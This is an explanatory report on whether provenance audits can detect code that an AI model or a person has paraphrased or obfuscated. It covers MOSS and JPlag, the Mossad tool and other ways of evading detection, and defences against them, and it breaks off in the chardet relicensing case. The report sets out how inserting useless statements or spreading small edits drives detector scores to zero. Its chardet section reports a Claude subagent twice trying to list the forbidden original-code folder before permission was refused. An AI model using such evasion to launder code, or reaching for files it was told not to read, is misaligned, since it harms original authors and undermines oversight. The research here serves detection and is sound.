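# Whether provenance audits of AI model outputs can survive paraphrase and deliberate obfuscation

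## What a provenance audit has to show

A provenance audit examines whether text or code derives from a particular source. Teachers have long run such audits on student essays and programs. When the work comes from an AI model, the auditor usually has the output and a candidate source, and sometimes a record of how the model worked. The auditor has to decide from this evidence whether the source contributed to the output. A model can quickly and easily paraphrase a source, restructure it or rename its parts, and each change removes some of the resemblance that audits have usually relied on.

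Software licensing is one area where provenance matters. A copyleft licence lets anyone use, modify and redistribute a program on condition that derived works carry the same terms. Anyone who wants looser terms needs the copyright holders' consent or new code that does not derive from the old. In March 2026 the maintainer of chardet, a Python library that detects character encodings, released a version under a permissive licence and presented it as a ground-up rewrite by an AI coding agent. The library's original author objected, and the maintainer responded by citing a similarity score close to 1%. *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting* (Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues, 2026) takes no side in the dispute and examines what such a score can show.

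Provenance also matters for credit. Anonymous programmers sued the code-sharing platform GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI over coding assistants trained on public projects. According to EFF (2025), a digital-rights group opposed to the claim, the programmers argued that the assistants produced snippets substantially similar to their own code with the authorship information stripped out, but did not allege copyright infringement. In September 2026 a United States appeals court affirmed the dismissal of this claim. Judge Miller (2026) held in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* that the assistants do not remove authorship information from an existing copy, because they create new works that never contained it. An audit could therefore establish that a snippet came from a programmer's code and still leave the programmer without a remedy on this kind of claim.

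Researchers who measure what models can do unaided also need to know where an output came from. If the published solution to a test problem was in a model's training data, or the model looked it up during the test, a correct answer is good evidence that the model can retrieve and adapt a solution, but much weaker evidence that it could have worked one out itself.

### Similarity, access and derivation

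Suppose that Ana publishes a function that averages the positive numbers in a list and returns zero if there are none:

```python
def mean_positive(values):
    total = 0
    count = 0
    for v in values:
        if v > 0:
            total = total + v
            count = count + 1
    if count == 0:
        return 0
    return total / count
```

A user pastes it into a chat with a language model and asks for a more compact version. The model returns this:

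```python
def avg_gains(xs):
    gains = [x for x in xs if x > 0]
    return sum(gains) / len(gains) if gains else 0
```

Chloe has never seen Ana's code. She works from a one-sentence description of the task, which mentions the zero, and writes this:

```python
def positive_average(numbers):
    s = 0
    n = 0
    for x in numbers:
        if x > 0:
            s += x
            n += 1
    return s / n if n else 0
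```

Similarity is a relation between two texts, and anyone who has both can measure it. Chloe's function is clearly more similar to Ana's than the model's is, because it has the same loop, the same test and the same pair of running totals. Access means that the writer could have consulted the source, which is true of the model but not of Chloe. Derivation is a causal link from source to output, and only the model's function has one. An auditor who relied only on similarity would therefore accuse Chloe and clear the model.

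Access does not prove derivation either. An AI agent may have Ana's file in its working folder and never open it. The link can also be indirect. In *Launder-Bench* (Hu, Pu and colleagues, 2026), an agent broke software projects down into descriptions of their behaviour and executable checks, then wrote new projects from the descriptions with the original code hidden. *Launder-Bench* counts the new projects as derived, although clean-room practice relies on a similar arrangement to produce code that does not infringe, with one team describing a program and a second team writing a new one from the description. An auditor therefore has to decide which links count as derivation before looking for them.

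Some shared details are stronger evidence of copying than others. All three functions return zero when the list has no positive numbers, but this match is no evidence of it, because Chloe's description asked for the zero. If Ana's function mistakenly skipped the last number and a second function did too, coincidence would be much harder to believe.

### How a source reaches an output

A model may have memorised Ana's function from its training data. An auditor can't tell from the conversation record, which looks the same whether the model recalled the function or composed it. The auditor needs the list of training data, a match too long to be chance, or a statistical test of whether the text was in the training set (membership inference). Even confirming that the function was in the training data proves only that the model had access to it. Its presence there also weakens any promise that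 an agent worked without the original, because a developer can keep a file out of the agent's workspace but, as Moumoula and colleagues point out, cannot enforce that separation on what the model learned in training.

An agent can also read the source during the task. A coding agent is a language model with tools for opening and editing files and running commands, and its session leaves behind prompts, logs and workspace contents. Moumoula and colleagues had agents rewrite whole projects with the original available, and found that only the session record revealed that the agents had read it. The two kinds of output evidence they tried, token similarity and retained details, did not. One line showing that the agent opened Ana's file proves access, but the absence of that line is evidence against access only if the log is complete and unedited.

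In the example, the user pasted the source into the prompt, so the chat log contains the source, the request and the output. This is about as direct as evidence of derivation gets. But the user and the company that runs the model hold the log, and an auditor who receives only the finished file can't see it. If the user later edits the output by hand, those changes leave traces only in the user's own drafts and version history.

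### How far a copy can move from its source

Software researchers sort pairs of similar code fragments, called clones, into four types. The definitions below follow *A Survey on the Evaluation of Clone Detection Performance and Benchmarking* (2020).

| Type | What differs between the two fragments | Ana's function after such a change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Spacing, layout and comments | A comment appears above the loop |
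| 2 | Also names and literal values | `total` becomes `s`, `count` becomes `n` |
| 3 | Also some statements, through addition, removal or change | The last three lines become one |
| 4 | The structure, while the function stays the same or similar | The model's compact version |

The first two types are clearly defined, but researchers disagree about how much structure a type 3 pair must share and how similarly a type 4 pair must behave.

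Each step defeats some kind of detector. Roy and Cordy's *Scenario-Based Comparison of Clone Detection Techniques* takes one short function, makes a graded series of edited copies, and estimates which tools would still find the match, based on their published properties rather than on running them. Tools that compare raw text are likely to fail once the names change. Tools that first split the program into tokens, such as "loop start" or "name", and replace every name with the same placeholder should cope with renaming but produce more false matches. Reordering statements that do not depend on one another should defeat most of these tools too, leaving mainly those that map the dependencies between statements. The hardest edits in the series swap statements around or turn one kind of loop into another, and a type 4 pair can differ much more than that.

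The clone types describe pairs of texts, not how either text was produced. Chloe's function fits the definition of a type 3 clone of Ana's, though neither was copied. Juergens, Deissenboeck and Hummel (2010), in *Code Similarities Beyond Copy & Paste*, avoided the word "clone" for this reason and coined "simion" for code that behaves alike whatever its origin. They had students write a function that separates valid from invalid email addresses, supervised them to prevent copying, and kept the 109 versions that passed the tests. Even with settings far more lenient than those used in practice, the better of two clone detectors matched fewer than 1% of pairs as whole clones and fewer than 10% on any fragment.

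That evidence suggests that Chloe's function resembles Ana's so closely in large part because the task is small and leaves few sensible ways to write it. On larger tasks, independent programmers mostly produce code with different structures and the same behaviour, which is type 4. The auditor's basic difficulty with code is that a copy, once rewritten enough, also becomes type 4 and falls into the same class as independent work.

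*Academic Plagiarism Detection* (Foltýnek, Meuschke and Gipp, 2019), a review of 239 papers, orders the forms of plagiarism in prose in a similar way, by what the copyist leaves intact. Verbatim copying preserves the characters. Swapping words for synonyms preserves the syntax and roughly corresponds to renaming variables in code. Paraphrase and translation change both the words and the sentence structure but preserve the meaning. In the form that preserves the least, the writer takes only the concept or structure of the source and describes it in entirely new words. The review calls this form hard to identify and even harder to prove. Ghostwriting falls outside this order because there is no source text to compare.

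Newspaper rewrites of news agency reports are a real example of the middle steps. In *METER*, Clough, Gaizauskas and colleagues (2002) collected British newspaper stories and the agency reports on the same events. In one pair, the agency's "drink-driver who ran into the Queen Mother's official Daimler" became a "DRUNK driver who ploughed into the Queen Mother's limo". Trained journalists judged that 300 of the 944 newspaper stories derived wholly from agency copy, 438 partly and 206 not at all.

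### Measuring a detector

Most detectors return a similarity score, the share of two works that they can match. Take ten programs that all do the same job as a given source. Five derive from it and five are independent, and a detector scores each against the source:

| | Similarity to the source |
|---|---|
| Derived | 82%, 61%, 34%, 22%, 9% |
| Independent | 40%, 25%, 18%, 12%, 6% |

If the auditor flags everything above 30%, they catch three of the five derived programs, a true positive rate of 60%. They also flag one of the five independent programs, a false positive rate of 20%. Lowering the threshold to 20% raises the true positive rate to 80% and the false positive rate to 40%.

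AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen derived program scores above a randomly chosen independent one. The five derived and five independent programs here form 25 pairs. The derived programs at 82% and 61% score above all five independent programs, the one at 34% above four, the one at 22% above three, and the one at 9% above one. The derived program therefore scores higher in 18 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.72. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Any detector also falls to 0.5 once rewrites are statistically indistinguishable from independent work.

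In *Evaluating Software Plagiarism Detection in the Age of AI*, Sağlam and Schmid (2025) object to judging detectors at one fixed threshold. Typical scores differ between collections of programs, so researchers can choose a threshold only after seeing the results, which lets them pick one that favours their own tool. The paper instead reports the gap between the scores of derived and independent programs. In the example, the median derived program scores 34% and the median independent one 18%, a gap of 16 points. Sağlam and Schmid also hold that no score can confirm plagiarism without human judgement.

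That caution is warranted when few of the screened programs derive from the source. If an auditor screens 1,000 programs, 10 of which derive from the source, then at the 30% threshold and the rates above, the detector flags 6 of those 10 and 198 of the other 990. About 97% of the flags are wrong, so a flag is only a reason to look more closely.

### Why the comparison must be with independent work on the same task

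Suppose the five independent programs were replaced with five that have nothing to do with the task, and these scored 5%, 4%, 3%, 3% and 2%. Every derived program would then score higher than every unrelated one, and the AUROC would rise from 0.72 to 1, even though the detector and the derived programs were the same. The new figure would measure the ability to recognise the task, which an auditor rarely needs because a program suspected of being copied from another usually does the same task.

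In real projects, Moumoula and colleagues found that shared software libraries did not distinguish their agents' rewrites from versions written independently. The rewrites kept 54% of the outside libraries that the originals used, against 10% for unrelated projects. But when one of the researchers wrote an independent version of each project from a description of what it had to do, these versions also used 54% of the original's libraries. Library overlap separated rewrites from independent versions with an AUROC of 0.45, though this estimate is rough because there were only six independent versions, one per project. The libraries a program needs depend on what it does, so a program that swaps faces in video needs the same image-processing libraries whoever writes it.

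The same is true of news stories. Clough and colleagues found that counting shared single words classified the stories better than counting shared runs of three or more words. They had expected the longer runs to expose reuse, as earlier work had suggested. They believe the runs did worse partly because reporters who independently cover the same event quote the same people, so longer runs match by chance.

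Hu and colleagues use this comparison to set a separate threshold for each source. They score independent projects in the same field against the source, and treat a match as evidence of derivation only if it exceeds the highest of those scores. In the ten-program example, the threshold is 40%. The derived programs at 82% and 61% exceed it. The derived program at 34%, which the fixed threshold detected, no longer counts as a match, and neither does the independent program that the fixed threshold wrongly flagged.

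## Matching copied student programs with MOSS and JPlag

In a programming course, every student solves the same task and most work independently, so the similarity scores of honest pairs show how alike two solutions can be without copying. Auditors in other settings struggle to get such a comparison. Teachers of large classes don't have time to read every pair, since 50 submissions form 1,225 pairs and 626 form almost 200,000. They use a program to score the pairs and then read the highest-scoring ones.

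Most checks for copying in student programs use MOSS or JPlag. MOSS (Measure of Software Similarity) dates from 1994, and *On Plagiarism and Software Plagiarism* (2026) still describes it as the most used. JPlag is open source, so researchers can add new defences to it and test them. People also present similarity scores as evidence outside the classroom, which is why Moumoula and colleagues ran similar detectors on their rewrites of whole projects.

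### How winnowing chooses fingerprints

MOSS keeps a small set of fingerprints for each file, because storing every fragment of every file would take more space than the files themselves. It then looks for files that share fingerprints. *Winnowing* (Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken, 2003) describes how to choose the fingerprints.

The first step removes capitals, spaces and punctuation, which leaves `adorunrunrunadorunrun`. The second step lists every run of *k* consecutive characters, called a *k*-gram. With *k* = 5, the first is `adoru`, the next starts one character later, and there are 17 in all. The third step turns each *k*-gram into a number, its hash, by a fixed formula, so that equal *k*-grams always get equal numbers. With made-up hashes, the result is:

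```
adoru 77   dorun 74   orunr 42   runru 17   unrun 98   nrunr 50
runru 17   unrun 98   nruna  8   runad 88   unado 67   nador 39
adoru 77   dorun 74   orunr 42   runru 17   unrun 98
```

The last step slides a window along the hashes and keeps the smallest number in each window. With a window of four, the first contains 77, 74, 42 and 17, so 17 becomes a fingerprint. The same 17 is the smallest number in the next two windows, so they add nothing. The fourth window contains 17 twice, and the method breaks ties by keeping the rightmost, so the second 17 becomes a new fingerprint. In total, the method keeps five of the 17 hashes as fingerprints (17, 17, 8, 39 and 17). MOSS stores each one with its position so that it can show the teacher where the match is.

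The user sets two lengths. Nothing shorter than *k* counts as a match, because each hash covers *k* characters. Every shared run of *t* characters or more is certain to produce a match, provided that the window size is

*w* = *t* − *k* + 1.

In the example, *k* is 5 and *w* is 4, so *t* is 8. A run of *t* characters contains *t* − *k* + 1 *k*-grams, exactly enough to fill one window. If two documents share the run, they both contain that window. The choice of the smallest hash depends only on the numbers inside the window, so both documents keep the same fingerprint.

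Suppose another text contains the words "Fun, a do run". It shares the eight letters `unadorun` with the song, and their four *k*-grams have the hashes 67, 39, 77 and 74. The algorithm keeps 39 from both texts, which reveals the match. A shared run of five, six or seven letters may go undetected.

Simpler ways of choosing fingerprints give no such guarantee. Keeping every hundredth hash fails if someone adds one character at the start, because all later positions shift. An older method kept the hashes divisible by a fixed number. When Schleimer and colleagues tried it on 500,000 web pages, they found a stretch of almost 30,000 characters with no fingerprints.

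Winnowing also keeps only a small fraction of the hashes. When the window moves one step, the old and new windows together cover *w* + 1 hashes. A new fingerprint appears only if the smallest of these has just left the window or just entered it. With random hashes, this happens with probability 2/(*w* + 1). For a window of 100 the formula gives 1.98%, and on the web pages winnowing kept 1.99% of the hashes. The paper also proves that any method that uses only the contents of each window must keep at least 1.5/(*w* + 1) of the hashes to give the same guarantee.

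### What MOSS does with programs

Before comparing source code, MOSS removes comments and layout and replaces every variable name with the same symbol, using a separate first stage for each programming language. An early version matched two passages only if consistently renaming the variables in one produced the other. Schleimer and colleagues found that using a single symbol for all names worked just as well once they raised *k* by one. Teachers can also submit the code they handed out with the assignment, and MOSS discards any matches with it.

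The choice of *k* determines which matches are dismissed as coincidence. Schleimer and colleagues report, from informal trials, that each type of document has a fairly sharp threshold. At one value of *k* the matches are mostly copying, and at a slightly smaller value many obvious false matches appear. They also report that nobody had ever notified them of a false positive, by which they mean a hash collision, where two different passages happen to get the same number. Two students who independently write the same loop produce a real match, so the absence of collisions doesn't protect them. Stanford's *A System for Detecting Software Similarity*, the page through which teachers reach MOSS, warns that the scores "are certainly not a proof of plagiarism" and that someone must still read the code.

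### How JPlag covers a program with tiles

*Finding Plagiarisms among a Set of Programs with JPlag* (Prechelt, Malpohl and Philippsen, 2002) describes a different method that achieves a similar result. JPlag parses each program into a sequence of tokens that leaves out names, types and values. If a student changes `total` to `s` throughout Ana's function, the tokens and the score do not change.

JPlag then compares two sequences by greedy string tiling. Wise developed this algorithm, described in *YAP3*, after noticing that students shuffle independent pieces of code. The algorithm finds the longest run of unmarked tokens that occurs in both programs, marks it as a tile, and repeats until no shared run reaches a minimum match length. The similarity score depends on how much of the two programs the tiles cover. If a student swaps two functions, each function still forms its own tile, so the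 score hardly changes.

MOSS withstands the same disguises. In *Mossad*, Devore-McDonald and Berger (2020) changed the names and comments in 30 student files, and the MOSS scores did not change. When they rearranged the functions within each file, most scores again stayed the same and none fell below 85%.

Both tools count only matches above a minimum length, because short runs of tokens occur in almost any two programs. Ana's and Chloe's functions would share "loop start" and "assign" even if one computed averages and the other sorted names. The minimum keeps such matches out of the score, but it is also the weak point of both tools, because a student can hide copying by breaking the copied code into runs shorter than the minimum.

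### How a few edits bring the score to zero

In *Same Same But Different*, Maisch, Schmid and colleagues (2026) illustrate the problem using `printRoots`, a Java function that takes the square root of each whole number below *n*, adds one and prints the result. Their edited version prints the same numbers.

| Step | Original | Edited version |
|---|---|---|
| Count up to *n* | `for (int i=0; i<n; i++)` | `int i = 0;` then `while (i < n)`, with `i++;` as the last line of the loop |
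| Take the root | `double d = sqrt(i);` | Unchanged |
| Add one | `d++;` | Moved into the next step |
| Print | `println(d);` | `println(++d);` |

The token sequences, in which "apply" stands for a call to another function, are:

```
Original: method start / variable / loop start / variable / assign /
          variable / apply / assign / apply / loop end / method end

Edited:   method start / variable / variable / loop start / variable /
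          apply / apply / assign / assign / loop end / method end
```

Maisch and colleagues line the sequences up and mark four matching runs: "method start, variable", "loop start, variable", "apply, assign" and "loop end, method end". These cover eight of the eleven tokens on each side. But each run has only two tokens, so with a minimum match length of 3 the detector discards all four and reports a similarity of 0%. (Strictly, the sequences also share the three tokens "variable, loop start, variable", so a detector that tries every alignment would need a minimum of 4 to report 0%.)

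The amount of change therefore matters less than where the changes are. A student who rewrites half of a long program and leaves the other half alone still has long matching runs. Small edits spread evenly throughout the program can leave most tokens unchanged but still make every matching run too short to count.

Normalisation lets the detector match the two versions in the example. Suppose the detector first turns every `for` loop into a `while` loop and moves any value that the program uses only once to the place where it is used. Both versions then become a `while` loop around the single statement `println(sqrt(i++) + 1)`, so their tokens are identical and the score is 100%.

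### The assumption that evasion costs more than the assignment

For a long time teachers had little reason to worry about such edits, because a student had to make them by hand, and anyone who could restructure a whole program without breaking it could presumably have written it. Mike Joy, who helped create a third detector, Sherlock, told Devore-McDonald and Berger that students who can plagiarise and escape detection "can program to a good standard already". This assumption was about students, though, and *On Plagiarism and Software Plagiarism* points out that companies may have far more resources and stronger incentives.

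In *Cheating Cheating Detectors*, Collberg, Myles and Stepp (2004) made eight altered copies of a short Java program with automatic tools, most of them from a kit for studying how to protect software against piracy. MOSS found a 98% match for the copy whose only change was a simple renaming, and no similarity for the other seven. Collberg and colleagues tested only one small program, and they noted that a person glancing at many of the copies would still see large shared regions.

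Devore-McDonald and Berger removed that last safeguard with Mossad, a program that automatically disguises other programs. Mossad inserts useless statements taken from the program itself and from a small stock of common ones. After each insertion, it compiles the old and new versions and keeps the change only if the compiled code is identical, which proves that the program still behaves the same way. It then runs the detector and repeats the process until the score falls below a target. One added token changes every *k*-gram that spans it, so a modest number of insertions can destroy most of the fingerprints a copy shares with its source.

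They tested Mossad on student solutions to three short C assignments, with five programs from each as sources and a target score of 25%.

| Detector | Mean score, disguised copies | Mean score, student programs |
|---|---|---|
| MOSS | 15.4% | 26.2% |
| JPlag | 1.1% | 28.2% |
| Sherlock | 6.2% | 24.1% |

The MOSS figure for student programs is high partly because MOSS reports only the 250 most similar pairs in a large class. Even so, a teacher reading down that list would see many honest pairs before a disguised one. Mossad usually made each copy in less than ten minutes. Because its insertions are random, it could also make 30 copies of the same program that did not resemble one another. Among the most similar pairs of these copies, the MOSS score averaged 12.1% and never exceeded 27%.

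Reading the code did not help much either. Thirty doctoral students in a course for future teaching assistants had 20 minutes to grade ten programs, a mixture of ordinary, disguised and deliberately scrambled ones. They rated the disguised programs almost as readable as the ordinary ones, and none reported anything suspicious. However, they did not have the source next to the copy, as a teacher who suspected a particular pair would. In practice, teachers compare few pairs this way. In two informal surveys by Devore-McDonald and Berger, about half of the teachers said they inspected almost no solutions by hand.

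The same paper offers a partial remedy, in which a teacher compiles all the submissions with an optimising compiler and gives MOSS the compiled code. The compiler deletes statements that do nothing, and this reversed the insertions in all three assignments. But compilers also add standard code that matches between any two programs, and the teacher has to trace each match back to the original source lines. The method does not work for languages without a suitable compiler.

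### Removing what has no effect

A detector can also determine which statements affect the result by using a program dependence graph, which has a point for each statement and an arrow wherever one statement depends on another. In Ana's function, an arrow runs from `total = 0` to `total = total + v` because the second statement uses the value set by the first. Another arrow runs from `if v > 0` to `total = total + v` because the condition decides whether the addition happens. No arrow connects `total = 0` and `count = 0`, so their order makes no difference. A useless inserted statement has no path of arrows to the result.

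In 2006 Chao Liu and colleagues built a detector, GPLAG, that compares such graphs directly. Renaming and reordering leave the graph largely intact, though Devore-McDonald and Berger expect that inserting unnecessary branches could defeat GPLAG. Computing time is the larger obstacle, because no known method finds one graph inside another quickly in all cases. Maisch and colleagues consider direct graph comparison infeasible in practice.

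Token sequence normalisation uses a dependence graph without comparing graphs. Sağlam and Schmid explain that the method first records which values each token reads and changes. It builds a graph from these records, deletes the tokens that affect nothing, and puts the rest in a standard order that respects the dependencies. JPlag then compares the normalised sequences in the usual way. Each program has to be normalised only once, however many others JPlag compares it with.

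Sağlam and Schmid tested the method on four Java and two C++ assignments, using programs that automatically insert useless statements. Without normalisation, the median copy scored between 5% and 20% against its source, depending on the assignment. On one Java assignment, a game of noughts and crosses, the median copy scored slightly lower than the median honest pair. With normalisation, the medians on the four Java assignments rose to between 97% and 100%, and the scores of copies and honest pairs no longer overlapped.

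On the C++ assignments the medians rose only to 39% and 43%. Sağlam and Schmid made the C++ copies with Mossad and the Java copies with a different tool, so the gap may come from the language, the tool or both. The near-perfect Java result is strong evidence that normalisation can undo the insertion of useless code, but weaker evidence that it will do so in every language.

### Joining broken matches

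Token sequence normalisation barely changes the scores of refactored copies, because these copies contain no dead code. For the same four Java assignments, Sağlam and Schmid also made copies with a program that applies refactorings at random places. The median scores were 14% to 35% without normalisation and 13% to 34% with it.

*Mitigating Obfuscation Attacks on Software Plagiarism Detectors via Subsequence Merging*, by Sağlam, Niehues and colleagues, describes match merging, a defence that does not depend on the type of edit. A disguise can lower the similarity score only by altering the token sequence. Any such edit inserts, deletes or moves tokens, which splits long matches into short ones. Match merging finds short matches that follow one another in the same order in both programs, with no other match between them, and joins them across the gap.

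In `printRoots`, the four matching runs come in the same order in both versions, with gaps of at most two tokens between them. A detector that bridges gaps of that size needs no information about `for` and `while` loops to join all four runs into a single match, which easily exceeds the minimum length.

The drawback of merging is that it also raises the scores of independent programs, which contain scattered short matches too. In Sağlam and Schmid's tests, merging raised the median score of refactored copies to between 25% and 43%, and raised the median for honest pairs by 1 to 7 points. For the C++ copies with useless insertions, merging and normalisation together worked much better than either alone, with medians of about 74%.

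These defences also make evasion slow again, at least for a program that works by trial and error. Sağlam and Schmid ran Mossad on 20 small C++ programs and had it insert statements until JPlag's score fell to 25%. Without defences, the median copy took 24 minutes for one assignment and 48 for the other, and was about twice as long as its source. With both defences on, the medians rose to 110 and 190 minutes, and the typical copy was more than four times as long as its source. A submission that long stands out even without a comparison. The copies' 25% score was also still above the 10% to 15% or so that honest pairs usually scored.

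### Reversing refactoring, one rule at a time

Nocte, which Maisch and colleagues built, applies the repair from the `printRoots` example on a larger scale. It first turns each program into a code property graph, which combines the program's grammatical structure, the order in which its parts run, and the dependencies between them. Nocte then applies 14 rules. One turns `for` loops into `while` loops, another moves a value used only once to the place where it is used, and others remove empty methods or reverse an `if` with a negated condition. Nocte applies each rule until it no longer fits anywhere, since one change can make another possible. It also removes useless statements, sorts the remaining ones, and passes the resulting tokens to JPlag.

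Maisch and colleagues tested Nocte on four Java assignments with 1,037 student programs and 540 disguised or AI-generated ones. They measured separation, the gap between the median copy and the median honest pair. On refactored copies, Nocte's separation was 76 to 92 points, compared with 23 to 39 for match merging. Token sequence normalisation again made no difference.

The test copies contained only refactorings that Nocte's rules cover, so the result does not show how well Nocte would handle other refactorings. The test does show that the rules work on code that the rules themselves did not generate, because Maisch and colleagues wrote the disguising program separately, with a different technique.

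This limit comes from how normalisation works. Each rule consists of a pattern to find, a pattern to replace it with, and conditions under which the replacement leaves the program's behaviour unchanged. If nobody has written a rule for a copyist's change, the change stays. A change can also stay because a rule's conditions aren't met. For example, Nocte moves a value only if its analysis can establish that the value stays the same until the program uses it. Looser conditions would catch more copies, but they would also change what some programs do and could make unrelated ones look alike.

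Adding rules is easy for small changes, such as another type of loop, but much harder for large ones. In the compact version of Ana's function, the model replaced the running total with Python's built-in `sum`. A rule could turn every running total into `sum` and bring the two versions closer, but it would do the same to Chloe's function, which she wrote independently. Each new rule removes a difference that a copyist might have introduced, but that difference may also be one of the few between two honest solutions. If the rules left only the program's behaviour to compare, all correct solutions to an assignment would look the same.

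Nocte's 14 rules are far from that point, but they did make honest pairs more similar on the two larger assignments, by an amount that Maisch and colleagues class as small. They leave changes of algorithm and the replacement of code with library calls outside Nocte's scope. Sağlam and colleagues also place such changes outside the scope of plagiarism detection in general, whether a person or a tool does the checking.

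### Copies rewritten by GPT-4

A language model can mix all these types of change and needs no list of them. Sağlam and Schmid had GPT-4 rewrite student programs from five assignments. The median copy scored between 20% and 67% against its source, depending on the assignment. Maisch and colleagues also used GPT-4, and for one assignment they give the median JPlag scores for three types of copy side by side:

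| How the copy was made | Median similarity to the source |
|---|---|
| Useless statements inserted | 19.6% |
| Refactored by a program | 18.2% |
| Rewritten by GPT-4 | 60.8% |

GPT-4's copies thus kept much more of their source than the copies made by simpler programs, and on some assignments JPlag could recognise most of them without any defence. But their scores varied widely. On one of the C++ assignments, a quarter of GPT-4's copies scored below 10%, which is roughly the score of the median pair of honest programs. Sağlam and Schmid found that the assignment affected the scores more than the wording of the request did.

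The defences helped less here than against the other disguises. Match merging raised the medians in Sağlam and Schmid's tests to between 23% and 84%, with the smallest gain on the assignment where JPlag had done worst. Maisch and colleagues tested merging, token sequence normalisation and Nocte on GPT-4's copies, and none clearly separated the copies from honest work. They found some changes in the copies that further rules could reverse, such as new types of loop, but also different algorithms and calls to library functions, which no short rule can reverse.

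These figures are weak evidence about current models. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and it rewrote programs clumsily by later standards. For three programs of more than 300 lines, Sağlam and Schmid could not get a valid copy from it in over 50 attempts. Neither study could confirm that GPT-4's copies still did what the originals did. A model that makes fewer mistakes can change more of a program and still return a working version, so newer models could leave less similarity than GPT-4 did.

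Sağlam and Schmid also had GPT-4 solve three assignments from the description alone, 50 times each. The median similarity between two of its solutions was between 20% and 33%, even though none was derived from another, compared with 0% to 6% between two students' solutions. If a language model may have written both the suspected source and the suspected copy, an auditor who uses only human solutions as a baseline can mistake ordinary resemblance for copying. The auditor also needs independent solutions from the same model.

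### Birthmarks in compiled programs

All these methods need source code, but people who copy commercial software often distribute only the compiled program. A software birthmark is a set of features that an auditor can extract from a program, often from its compiled form, and use to recognise a copy. It must be resilient, meaning that the features survive when someone disguises the program, and credible, meaning that independently written programs have different features.

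Ginger Myles and Christian Collberg proposed the *k*-gram birthmark in 2005. It uses *k*-grams like those in winnowing but takes them from compiled Java, which is a list of simple instructions called bytecode. If four instructions in a row are `aload_0`, `getfield`, `ifnull` and `return`, the 2-grams are the three neighbouring pairs. The birthmark is the set of distinct *k*-grams in the program, ignoring their order and how often each occurs. Two birthmarks can be compared with the Dice index, which is twice the number of shared *k*-grams divided by the sum of the two sets' sizes. Programs with 10 and 14 distinct 2-grams, 9 of them shared, have a Dice index of 18/24, or 0.75.

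In July 2026, Fedorov, Monden and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of LLM-assisted Code Plagiarism Using k-gram Software Birthmarks*, tested whether this simple method still works on code that a language model has rewritten. They took 352 Java files from open-source projects and had three models rewrite each one: ChatGPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Claude-Haiku-4.5. They compared each rewrite with its original, and each original with files from other projects. Their measure combines the resilience rate *r*, the share of rewrites recognised, with the credibility rate *c*, the share of unrelated files correctly cleared:

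H = 2 / (1/*r* + 1/*c*)

The measure is high only if both rates are high. A birthmark that correctly identified 90% of the rewrites as copies but only 50% of the unrelated files as independent would score 0.64.

Excluding single instructions and one poor comparison method, the average was 0.93 for the rewrites by Claude-Haiku-4.5 and by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and 0.86 for those by ChatGPT-5.1-Codex-Mini. Sequences of two or three instructions worked best, because single instructions occur in nearly every program and longer sequences break more easily when a model rearranges the code. Setting *k* in MOSS involves the same compromise. The order of the *k*-grams was a poor guide, as a comparison that used it averaged only 0.28, while the Dice index averaged 0.95.

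The scores are probably too favourable. Fedorov and colleagues chose each method's threshold on the same files they used to measure it, so each score is the best the method could have achieved on those files. All three rewriters were also small, inexpensive models. ChatGPT-5.1-Codex-Mini produced the rewrites that were hardest to recognise and the fewest that failed to compile, 10 compared with 39 and 54 for the other two. This fits the idea that a more capable model can change more without breaking the program, though Fedorov and colleagues did not analyse what each model changed.

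A more serious problem is that the unrelated files came from other projects and mostly served other purposes, so a birthmark could score well just by recognising what a file does. An auditor can't rely on birthmarks to tell a copy from an independent program with the same purpose until someone tests them against independent solutions to the same task, as in the student tests.

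## The chardet rewrite and 69 repeated rewrites of other projects

Dan Blanchard, the maintainer of chardet, had no baseline of honest solutions when he cited a JPlag score in defence of his rewrite.

### The dispute over chardet 7.0.0

Mark Pilgrim created chardet in 2006 by porting Mozilla's detection library to Python, and published it under the LGPL, a copyleft licence. He withdrew from the internet in 2011, and Blanchard took over the following year. In 2015 Python's developers considered adding chardet to the standard library that ships with Python, but the licence was an obstacle. *The relicensing of chardet* (Corbet, 2026) quotes Blanchard writing in 2021 that he would change the licence if he could, but had no way to.

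In early March 2026 Blanchard released version 7.0.0 under the permissive MIT licence. He had made it in five days using Claude, Anthropic's language model, as a coding agent. The new version kept the old name and public functions, so other programs could switch to it without changes. Two days later Pilgrim reappeared and wrote that the maintainers had no right to change the licence, because they had "ample exposure to the originally licensed code" and had not worked in a clean room.

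*Can coding agents relicense open source through a “clean room” implementation* (Willison, 2026) reproduces much of Blanchard's reply. Blanchard conceded that the people who knew the old code had not been kept separate from those who wrote the new code. But he called clean-room practice "a means to an end, not the end itself". The end was new code that did not derive from the old, which he believed he could demonstrate by measurement. JPlag measured a maximum similarity of 1.29% between version 7.0.0 and the previous release, while other releases mostly scored between 80% and 93%.

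### Clean rooms and the Altai test

A clean room keeps the programmers who write the new version away from the original code, so they work only from another team's description of it. Compaq used this method in 1982 to reproduce the functions of the IBM BIOS, the built-in software that starts a personal computer. If the two programs later turn out to look alike, the company can use its records to show that its programmers had nothing to copy from. Moumoula and colleagues point out that the method's value has always come from this documented separation, not from how different the result looked.

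The question in copyright law is different, and a United States appeals court set out a three-step test for it in *Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992). The court found that a program rewritten in a clean room did not infringe. In the first step, abstraction, a court describes the original program at several levels, from its overall purpose through its structure to its individual lines. In the second, filtration, it removes everything that copyright does not protect, such as ideas, standard idioms, and elements that efficiency or outside constraints dictate. In the third, comparison, it checks whether what remains appears in the other program.

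Ana's function from the first section shows how much the filter can remove. Its purpose, averaging the positive numbers in a list, is an idea. The loop with two running totals is a standard way to compute an average, and the check for an empty list prevents a division by zero. That leaves a court almost nothing to compare, so the model's compact version would probably not infringe, even though the user pasted Ana's code into the prompt. A provenance audit would still find that the compact version derives from Ana's, because it tests whether the source contributed to the output, whether or not any protected material survived.

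### What Claude read during the rewrite

Blanchard later published transcripts of the rewriting sessions, together with an account of every time Claude had seen old chardet code. In his instructions he had told Claude not to look at the old code and to start from an empty repository. On the first day, one of Claude's subagents (helper agents that the main agent starts for a subtask) twice tried to list the folder that held the old code, and Blanchard refused permission both times. After that, old source files entered the sessions as follows:

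| Date | Old files that Claude read | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| 25 February, two sessions | `charsets.py`, which sorts encodings by era | Blanchard asked for it |
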